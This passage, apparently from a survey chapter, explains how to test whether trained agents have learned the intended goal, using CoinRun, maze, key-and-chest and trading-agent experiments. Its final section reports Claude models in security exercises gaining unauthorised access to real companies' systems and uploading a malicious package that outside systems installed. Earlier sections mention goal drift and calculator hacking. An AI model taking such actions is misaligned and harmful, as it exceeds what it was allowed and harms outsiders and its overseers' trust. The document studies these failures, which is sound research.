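Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher shares reduced it further. On Waterbirds, ordinary training leaves a serious weakness even though 5% of the training pictures are mismatched. A possible reason for the difference is that 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, while Waterbirds has only 240 mismatched training pictures.

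When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed at random within only the last 20% of the level, the agent still learned to get coins anywhere.

A similar change to the training was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. Larger regions improved the results, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because going to the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese, so training does little to discourage that behavior.

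Rare counterexamples can also fail for a mathematical reason, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose 2% of levels have a moved coin. An agent that always goes right loses at most 10 in each of these, so its average reward is at most 0.2 below that of a perfect coin-seeker. Training that stops within 0.2 of the best possible average could produce either agent. The paper proposes minimising the largest regret instead:

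min_π max_e [V*(e) − V_π(e)]

Here V_π(e) is the average reward that policy π earns in level e, and V*(e) is the most that any policy could earn there. The regret of running past a coin can be as high as 10, even if such levels are rare. Group DRO, which trains a classifier on its worst group, has a similar aim. Regret also allows for levels in which no policy can do well. The result for average reward shows only that training can return the wrong policy, and the 2% experiment shows that a small share of counterexamples is sometimes enough to prevent this.

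### Colour against shape in a maze

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which lay in a random place each time. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. This is a cue-conflict test for an agent, since one object has the right colour and the other the right shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. (The experimenters left out runs in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem.)

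Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a much larger experiment. Shape tended to matter more than colour, as Ritter and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some on one object and some on two in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

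The two results are compatible if the preference depends on the particular objects. A single pair, gem against line, can't show whether colour in general outweighs shape. A gem may also show more of its colour than a thin line does, and the amount of the image a cue covers can decide which cue a system follows. In Brown and Young's mazes, black had the weakest influence of any colour or shape, possibly because the walls were black too.

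Testing many pairs also let Brown and Young check whether an agent's choices were coherent. They gave each object a score s and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

If an agent usually picks A over B and B over C, these scores imply that it will usually pick A over C. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' behaviour with unfamiliar pairs was therefore far from random, even though training had never rewarded them for choosing consistently among these objects. Each agent came from a single random seed, and all had the same type of network, so the preference for shape may not hold for other designs.

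### Translating the classifier tests

Most of the designs for classifiers have a direct counterpart for agents:

| Classifier test | Agent test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mismatched pictures** | Situations in which candidate goals call for different actions | CoinRun levels with the coin away from the end |
| **Cue-conflict image** | A choice between objects that each share one property with the training goal | A yellow gem and a red line |
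| **Contrast set** | A group of near-identical levels | One level with the coin in several places |
| **Background swap** | New scenery with the same layout and goal | Different wall and sky patterns |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | Success rate in the worst combination | The lowest success rate across coin positions and types of scenery |

Changing only the scenery should not change the agent's actions. If new wall patterns make the agent fall into holes even when the coin is at the end of the level, its failures in levels with both new patterns and a moved coin are little evidence about its goal.

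Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, adapted contrast sets to robots that follow written instructions. A tester can edit the instruction or the scene, and either edit may or may not change the correct behaviour. In a simulation with coloured blocks, they reversed the directions in the instructions, for example from "right" to "left". The robot policy then performed well below its average, and in one test the robot kept pushing the block to the right. But the policy performed well when they moved the block it was supposed to push.

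Unlike tests with text or pictures, physical tests require someone to put the objects back. To save effort, Anwar and colleagues did not reset the simulated table between related tests. A test whose edit kept the goal the same could then start with the task already done, so they left such edits out. The simulation therefore had no controls in which the wording changed but the correct behaviour did not, which makes a poor score after an edit harder to interpret.

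### A test with 100 pairs of levels

An invented test for CoinRun shows how to combine these ideas. Each pair starts from one level with the coin at the end. The second version is identical except that the coin lies on a side ledge that an agent heading for the end would not touch. The agent plays both versions, and the tester records whether it takes the coin (which ends the episode), goes to the end without it, or does neither. In the original version, reaching the end and taking the coin are the same thing. Suppose the 100 pairs come out like this:

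| | Takes the moved coin | Goes to the end | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Succeeds in the original** | 18 pairs | 62 pairs | 10 pairs |
| **Fails in the original** | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 5 pairs |

The agent gets the coin in 90% of the original levels and 20% of the edited ones, or 55% overall. It gets the coin in both versions of only 18 pairs, and this is its contrast consistency. The 62 pairs in the top row are the main evidence that it pursues the end of the level. In each of them, the agent could complete the level but left the coin behind when only the coin moved. The five pairs in which it failed twice are almost no evidence about its goal, because those levels may just be too hard.

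Langosco and colleagues measured how often competence failures occurred on levels like those in training, and how often the agent missed the coin on levels where it had been moved. These rates don't show whether an agent that missed the coin on a particular level could have completed the original version of that level. Testing the agent on both versions of each level would show this. If the policy or the monsters behave partly at random, the tester should run each version several times, because the result of a single run may be due to chance.

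The third outcome needs its own column. Imagine a second agent that also gets the coin in 90% of the originals and 20% of the edited levels, but goes to the end in only 5 edited levels and does neither in 75. Its success rates are identical to the first agent's, yet it mostly gets stuck. Leaving out the "neither" runs, as the shape-bias formula does, would make matters worse. The coin's share would be 20 / 85, or about 24%, for the first agent and 20 / 25, or 80%, for the second, which would look like a strong preference for coins. (For robots, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, similarly report how often a robot performs a new instruction and how often it performs the task it had practised in that scene: 13.2% and 60.9% for the best of three standard models.)

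The position of the moved coin matters as much as the scoring. If the coin lies on the route to the end, an agent that only goes right will run into it, and the episode will stop with a full reward. Both candidate goals then lead to the same result, just as both rules gave the same label for a gull on a beach. If half of the moved coins lay on the route, a perfect end-seeker would get the coin in 50% of the edited levels, which a reader could mistake for a partial interest in coins. With every coin off the route, it would get none. Random placement doesn't keep every coin off the route, as the crude policy's 55.50% in the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows.

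Letting the episode continue after the agent touches the coin does not reliably separate the two goals. An end-seeker would carry on to the right, but a coin-seeker might too, because training episodes always stopped at the coin and it never learned what to do afterwards. It is better to place the coin off the agent's route. The tester can find suitable positions by running the agent with the coin invisible and discarding any position the agent touches.

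The agent may miss a coin on a ledge because it can't climb up to it. Testers can check this with a third version of the level, where both the end wall and the coin are on a similar ledge. If the agent climbs that ledge but ignores the one with only the coin, inability is no longer a good explanation for missing the coin.

### Other goals that fit the results

Even a clear result in the paired test would be consistent with several goals. An agent that runs past the coin may be moving right, looking for a wall, or going to the place where levels usually end. The tester should list these possibilities first, because each may need its own level. Langosco and colleagues tested "move right" against "move to the wall" by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. This rules out a policy of stopping at the wall, and the experimenters conclude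 that the agent had learned to move right.

Examining the agent's critic, a component used in training to estimate future reward, would have suggested a different answer. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. In levels with a permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. As with information that a readout can recover from a classifier, the critic's estimates did not show what determined the agent's behaviour.

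An agent's training history can suggest more features to test. When Brown and Young trained agents first on one object and then on another, the agents still tended to favour features of the first. A tester who knew only about the second stage could easily miss those features.

Passing a test remains weak evidence because it rules out only the goals that the test could distinguish. The maze agent trained on a yellow line had learned to find it anywhere, so it would have passed any test that only moved the line. Only a test with a yellow gem and a line of another colour showed that its behaviour depended more on colour than on shape. Similarly, an agent that climbs every ledge for a coin might climb just as readily for any small yellow object.

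### Language-model agents and irrelevant tags

A paired test can examine more than an agent's goal. Building on the worst-group framework from work on classifiers, Yang and colleagues compared how often a language-model agent searched the web with and without an irrelevant web-index tag. On GSM8K, a second collection of mathematics problems, the tag raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. For an agent trained without the tag, adding it raised the share only from 0.1% to 1.5%. The large increase therefore came from the training, not from an effect the tag would have on any model.

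They also varied how reliably a tag accompanied search during training, using an answer-format instruction as the tag. On the original mathematics problems, the tag raised searches by 21.7 points when it had always accompanied search in training, by 11.7 points when it had done so 80% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Each figure comes from one training run of one fairly small model, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may not hold in other runs or models.

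The results with the agent's other tool, a Python interpreter, show why testers should check competence before drawing much from a pass. In training, the mathematics problems carried tags that suggested programming. These tags caused little unneeded use of Python on factual questions. But the agent had barely improved at mathematics during training, while it had improved a great deal at factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tag becomes tied to a tool only once the agent has learned to use that tool well. If so, an agent could pass this test early in training and fail it later, when it is more capable.

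## How acting over time changes the test

A tester chooses every picture that a classifier sees, but only an agent's starting position. The agent's own actions help determine the rest.

### Early choices can hide the evidence

Suppose a level opens with a fork. The upper path leads to a room with a coin on the left and the exit on the right. The lower path leads to a room where the coin lies directly in front of the exit, so only the upper room can separate "get the coin" from "reach the exit". Two agents both ignore the coin whenever they are in the upper room, but they behave differently at the fork:

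| | Takes the upper path | Takes the lower path | Gets the coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent A** | 10 runs | 90 runs | 90% |
| **Agent B** | 90 runs | 10 runs | 10% |

Agent A seems to seek coins reliably only because it rarely enters the upper room, where its behaviour would show that it doesn't. Reporting results from the upper room separately corrects the comparison but leaves only ten runs for agent A. Those ten may also be unusual, for instance if the agent goes up only when a monster blocks the lower path.

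An agent's actions can also create the informative situation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster on contact and was used up. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, which a 25-step test would not have shown.

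When an agent avoids the informative situation, the tester can put the agent there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish situations that a trained agent reaches by itself, those it could reach but doesn't, and valid ones that no sequence of actions could produce. They created the second kind by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting it take over a game from a person or another agent, and the third kind by editing the game.

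Their agents often failed. In the video game Amidar, the player scores by running along the line segments of a board while avoiding enemies. In one example, marking a single segment as already covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. With several segments covered, or with a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still. The difficulty of these two conditions doesn't explain the failures, because agents trained under them earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward.

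An agent placed in the upper room might therefore ignore the coin because it has never started there. The tester should also place it in the lower room in the same way. If it behaves normally there, being moved is less likely to explain why it ignored the coin, although the upper room may still be unfamiliar in other ways. Forced placement also can't show how often the agent would enter the upper room on its own, which matters for predicting its behaviour in use.

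### Steps in a run are not independent

If an agent walks right for 50 steps in each of 20 runs, the tester has 1,000 actions but far fewer independent observations. An agent that has gone past the coin will probably still be walking away from it on the next step. If any two steps in the same run have correlation ρ, then n runs of m steps are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations when the tester estimates an average. For 20 runs of 50 steps, that is about 39 observations if ρ = 0.5 and only 20 if ρ = 1. The simplest repair is to give each run a single result and calculate the margin of error from the number of runs. Runs of the same level also resemble one another, so the tester should use many levels.

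Language-model agents add another form of dependence, because a record of their earlier actions usually stays in the text they read before acting. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied its effect in a simulated hedge fund. The instructions told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to favour low emissions. They scored each quarter by

drift = 0.5 − 0.5(G − O)/T

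where G is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, O is the money in stocks that serve the opposing goal, and T is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if it all serves the other. A bad purchase affects the score until the agent sells the stock, and in quarters without investment the experimenters carried the last score forward. Ten quarterly scores are therefore much less informative than ten separate runs.

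All the tested models except GPT-4o-mini were from 2025, and these newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. The experimenters then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal.

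A tester can conveniently put a language-model agent in an informative situation by giving it a prepared history, but in this experiment the history itself changed some agents' behaviour. The tester can present the same portfolio with several histories and see whether the agent's choices change. If they don't, the result is more convincing, though it may still not hold for untested histories.

### Lack of skill or a different goal

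A single step in a maze usually has no correct label, unlike a picture of a gull. A step away from the coin may be a mistake or the start of a detour around a hole, so the tester has to judge longer stretches of behaviour. Even then, an agent that fails to reach the coin may be pursuing something else or may be unable to get there.

Goal misgeneralization requires the agent to stay competent. Langosco and colleagues formalise this by comparing two explanations of a run τ. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. In the other, it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions without pursuing anything:

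p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The weights η are the probabilities that the tester assigns to each reward function or device beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but the first explanation gives the runs a higher probability on average. In a small grid world, the method gave runs that went straight to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave runs that mostly wandered at random about 7%. The experimenters had written the rules that produced these runs. They acknowledge that, for trained agents in larger environments, the weights are hard to choose and the sums quickly become impossible to compute.

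A more practical check, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, uses two kinds of levels. An agent that pursues the unintended goal should score well on the intended goal in levels where the two goals agree, and on the unintended goal in levels where they differ. These scores show that the agent has kept its skills, but not that it could have achieved the intended goal where the goals differ. To test that, the tester needs another version of each level with only the intended goal present.

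Consider the maze agent that had trained on a yellow line and usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. If the intended goal is to reach lines, the tester can remove the gem and leave the red line where it was:

| Red line alone | Line and gem together | Likely interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reaches it** | Goes to the gem | It can reach the line but prefers the gem |
| **Reaches it** | Reaches neither | The combination disrupts its behaviour |
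| **Does not reach it** | Goes to the gem | It can't find or reach the line, or has no interest in it |
| **Does not reach it** | Reaches neither | It may lack the skill, so this is little evidence about its goal |

The third result is ambiguous because an agent that doesn't pursue lines won't fetch one even when nothing competes with it, whether or not it is able to. If the agent reaches the gem when it is put in the line's place, the route is not the problem, but the agent might still be unable to distinguish the line from the walls. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it can learn to perform well with little further training compared with learning from scratch. That is probably the best test of whether the agent can distinguish the line, but the extra training may also teach it a skill it lacked.

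An agent can fail in a way that shows it still has its skills. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot accurately and scored far worse than it would have by acting randomly. An agent that had merely lost its skills would be unlikely to score so badly.

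With language-model agents, a tester can measure the component skills separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how fully it uses those capabilities in a larger task. Most of the tested models did not use them fully. However, a model that can do each part may still have trouble combining them, so a shortfall need not mean that it is pursuing a different goal.

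The situations being compared also need to be equally difficult. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids written as text. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids but 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids, although its instructions gave the same goal. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

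### Keys and chests

An agent whose goal is to open chests will first look for a key, and so will an agent whose goal is to collect keys. Langosco and colleagues tested for this difference in a maze with keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

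The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it left the remaining chests closed and tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying. The experimenters describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

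*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The agent can open at most three chests in either case, so seven of the keys in the test are surplus. With ordinary training, the problem persisted until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys, whereas in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had greatly reduced the problem.

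To test whether an agent seeks keys as an end or only as a means of opening chests, a tester can start it with three keys in a maze with three chests. The first test has no other keys in the maze and checks whether the agent can find and open chests. The tester then adds keys away from the route and counts the agent's detours to them while a chest is still closed. Keys on the route don't count, because the agent can pick them up without a detour.

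In a similar test by Arghal and colleagues, an agent succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door. When the door was removed, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Some mistaken moves would approach the key by chance, so the 75% is hard to interpret without a comparison on the same grid with no key. In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

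These results show that the key attracts the agent, but not why. The agent may value keys, follow a habit, or wrongly expect the key to be useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games.

### Slightly confusing means with ends

A small reward for a means to an end can completely change which behaviour is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state −1, and the terminal state a large reward M. At each step, an agent trying to leave the common state has only a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. Once there, it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which leads back to the common state.

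Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of 5, a twentieth of M:

| Behaviour | Average true reward | Average mistaken reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Always move** | 0.97 | 1.03 |
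| **Stay in the instrumental state** | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will stay in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues describe such confusion as a mixture of a state's reward r and its value V, which measures how much reward can be expected from that state onwards, relative to the long-run average. A mistaken reward function r̂ has a degree of confusion β if, for some constants c > 0 and k,

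c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion above zero, the agent gets the worst average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example with M = 100, a β of just over 2% is enough. The instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the terminal state because it leads there immediately, so even a small share of its value outweighs its true reward of −1.

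The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions under which the problem probably arises more generally. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and some valuable low-reward states must be easy to revisit. They find a similar pattern in earlier experiments with Atari games, in which agents trained on reward functions learned from human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved back and forth below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues caution that learned reward functions are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

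In these cases the reward function favoured the means, whereas in the keys-and-chests maze it was correct and the agent still learned to favour keys. The behaviour can look the same, so a tester should check what the training rewarded before calling it goal misgeneralization. Even then, knowing the reward function isn't enough to tell which goal the agent learned.

An agent can also seem to start valuing a means as an end during a single run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told trading agents to pursue one goal temporarily, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then to switch to another, such as reducing emissions. All four models drifted more from the final goal after a longer first phase. But a longer first phase also leaves a longer record of similar actions, and they found that drift increased with the agents' tendency to continue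 patterns. The agents may therefore have been repeating their earlier actions without coming to value profit. Adding an equally long record of unrelated work would control for length, but not for this repetition.

### When the policy and its value estimate disagree

In the permeable-wall test, the CoinRun agent kept moving right although its critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic had learned different goals, and that neither was the intended one.

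The policy and the critic shared the same image-processing layers but had separate outputs. During training, the critic's estimates helped determine which actions to reinforce. After training, the policy chose actions without using those estimates, so the two could disagree in a situation as new as a permeable wall. In training, a high estimate at the wall was correct because the coin was always there, so a high estimate there doesn't necessarily reflect a separate goal.

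The two tasks also require different information. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that estimating future reward accurately requires details of the particular level that the best policy doesn't need. For example, moving right may be the best action in two levels even if one has a much longer route to the coin. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared networks with separate ones. Separation reduced the policy network's information about which training level the agent was in by 20% and increased the critic's by 35%.

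This partly resembles a classifier that represents a feature without using it, since the critic's estimates contain information that the policy's actions don't reflect. But the Waterbirds classifiers neglected information about the bird, the intended feature, so a new last layer could correct their answers. The CoinRun critic hardly responded to the coin, and an agent that followed its estimates would stop at the wall, which is no closer to what the designers wanted. The critic had also influenced the policy throughout training, unlike a readout that a tester adds afterwards.

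The critic is therefore most useful as a source of possible goals to test through behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. To find out whether the agent represents the coin, a tester could train a readout on the shared layers to locate moved coins. As with classifiers, success wouldn't show that the policy uses the information. The result could also change if the agent keeps learning, because the critic would again help determine which actions to reinforce.

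## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

An agent that walks to the end of a CoinRun level may want to reach the end, or it may want the coin and expect to find it there, as it always did in training. ("Wants" and "believes" are shorthand. An agent wants the coin, in this sense, if it does whatever it expects to lead to the coin.) Suppose the coin now lies on a side ledge, out of view from the starting point. Two goals and two beliefs give four possible agents:

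| | Expects the coin at the end | Knows the coin is on the ledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wants the coin** | Goes to the end, then turns back to search | Goes to the ledge |
| **Wants the end** | Goes to the end and stays | Goes to the end and stays |

Three of the four agents make the same first move. The tester can tell the two agents in the left column apart by watching what they do when they find no coin at the end, or by showing them the ledge beforehand. The two agents in the bottom row behave identically throughout because their goal doesn't depend on the coin's position, so the tester can't infer from their movements where they think the coin is.

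Neither test is conclusive. An agent that never had to search during training may not know how to, so it might stay at the empty end even though it wants the coin. Showing it the ledge changes its belief only if it recognises a coin in such an unusual place.

A tester can describe a classifier's reliance on a cue, such as a bird classifier's reliance on the background, without working out what the classifier believes. An agent, however, acts to achieve a goal, and the same goal leads to different actions under different beliefs. The tester could make a similarly modest claim about an agent, such as that moving the coin doesn't change its path, but this wouldn't predict what the agent does in a level with two exits. Vision-language models are an intermediate case, since a prompt that shifts their cue preference may do so by changing how they interpret the question.

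### Many ways to split the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious the problem is. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's entire policy π, so further observation can't help. The observer looks for a reward function R, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. The pair fits if

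p(R) = π

Every reward function fits some planner, because a planner can output π whatever the reward is. Three extreme pairs fit any policy at all:

| Reward function | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| **0 for everything** | Outputs π regardless of the reward |
| **1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other** | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| **−1 for the action the person takes, 0 for any other** | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

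An obvious response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so its program can't be much shorter than the program for π alone. The three extreme pairs need only π and a few extra lines, which puts them among the simplest. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. Reversing the sign of R, and having the planner reverse it back, produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen pair a very short program.)

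They also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the extreme pairs. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weaker for a small game-playing agent, because "wants to go right and avoids obstacles" is already a short description, though at best it would be about as simple as the extreme pairs.

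Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or as roughly rational planning, and that observation alone can't supply them. Tests of an agent's competence also depend on such an assumption. If an agent can climb a ledge but ignores the coin on it, the tester concludes that it doesn't want the coin, assuming that agents usually do what they can to get what they want.

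### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even if an agent plans perfectly, its behaviour fits many reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones remain indistinguishable with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which earlier researchers had shown never changes the best policy:

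R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

Suppose an agent can carry one key at a time, and Φ is 1 while it carries a key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the new reward function adds 0.9 for picking up a key, subtracts 0.1 for each step of carrying it, and subtracts 1 for using it. If the agent picks up a key, carries it for one step and then uses it, the discounted total of these changes is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.81 × 1 = 0. The new function appears to reward collecting keys, but it leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one.

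Chance is another source of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B, the reverse, or 5 for each all average 5, so the agent behaves the same way under all three. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to room A, the action is worth 10, 0 or 5 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the effects of actions have changed, a reward function that fits the training behaviour can give those actions any average reward. The result requires that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to.

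We can also infer little from an optimal agent's behaviour about rewards in states it never visits. If the coin was always at the end of the level in training, those states include every level where the coin has been moved. Data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity, but not the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

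### Predicting choices when beliefs are unknown

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from the opposite position, with a known goal and unknown beliefs. It assumes the agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, an internal model of causes and effects. The observer can see the utility and has data on the results of every decision. The agent is also "grounded", meaning its world model correctly predicts those results in the training environment.

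In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Of every 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of them and treatment 0 for 20. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at that level. The training data don't show how the other 60 would respond, so different world models can fit the data and disagree about them:

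| Belief about the other 60 | Treatment 1 works for | Treatment 0 works for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Least favourable to treatment 1** | 40 | 80 |
| **Most favourable to treatment 1** | 100 | 20 |

The system might therefore choose either treatment. In general, if a decision either succeeds (Y = 1) or fails, and the agent knows nothing else about the case, the observer can rule out decision d* when some other decision d satisfies

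P_d(z, Y = 1) − [P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0

Here z is the value the change imposes, and P_d is the probability in training under decision d. The first term is the lowest success rate d could have in the new setting, and the bracket is the highest d* could have. Testing whether treatment 1 rules out treatment 0 gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the reverse comparison gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

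If 90 of every 100 patients had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, the first comparison would give 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. The observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. The bound is useful when the new setting was common in training, but a tester usually wants to know about settings that were rare. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, cannot rule out any decision.

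The bounds also depend on knowing the goal. Suppose the system has learned to pursue a substitute for the patient's health. If the substitute is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the treatment works, the two lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to the patient's health, the data place no limit on the system's preference. A CoinRun tester is in nearly the same position, because the test is meant to find out how the coin relates to the learned goal.

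### Prediction without a unique goal

A tester may not need to identify the agent's exact goal. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the goal is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, if the coin will always be at the end, it doesn't matter whether the agent wants to get the coin or to reach the end.

Researchers can even forecast a model's behaviour without attributing any goal to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had predicted the direction of the change correctly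 84% of the time.

The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which had a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might reduce. The method also needs records of similar use, which don't exist for an agent with new powers or in a new kind of environment. Predicting that agent's behaviour requires some assumption about what carries over.

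### Models told that they were in a simulation

Language-model agents can form beliefs about whether a situation is real or a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined the effect of such beliefs in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During security exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

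The upload has a different meaning under each belief. If the model was certain that everything was simulated, it was doing the exercise and had misjudged the evidence. If it knew the systems were real, it was willing to harm outsiders to finish a task. If it was unsure, the act reflects both how likely it thought harm was and how much weight it gave to harm. In a simple model, an agent continues when

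p × H < B

where p is the probability that the systems are real, H is the weight it gives to the harm, and B is the value of finishing the task. With B = 1, an agent with p = 5% and H = 10 continues, and so does one with p = 50% and H = 1. The second cares much less about harm, but the act is the same.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, because they regularly wrote this in their reasoning. In September it retracted this conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown individual pieces of output from the incident in isolation, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its reasoning steps. When researchers paused the transcript at one point and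 asked the model how likely the target was to be real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

The researchers also edited the evidence in the transcripts and re-ran the models from points in them. This resembles a contrast set in which the edit changes the model's belief instead of the label.

| Model | Added evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
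| **Mythos 5** | Technical signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| **Mythos 5** | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
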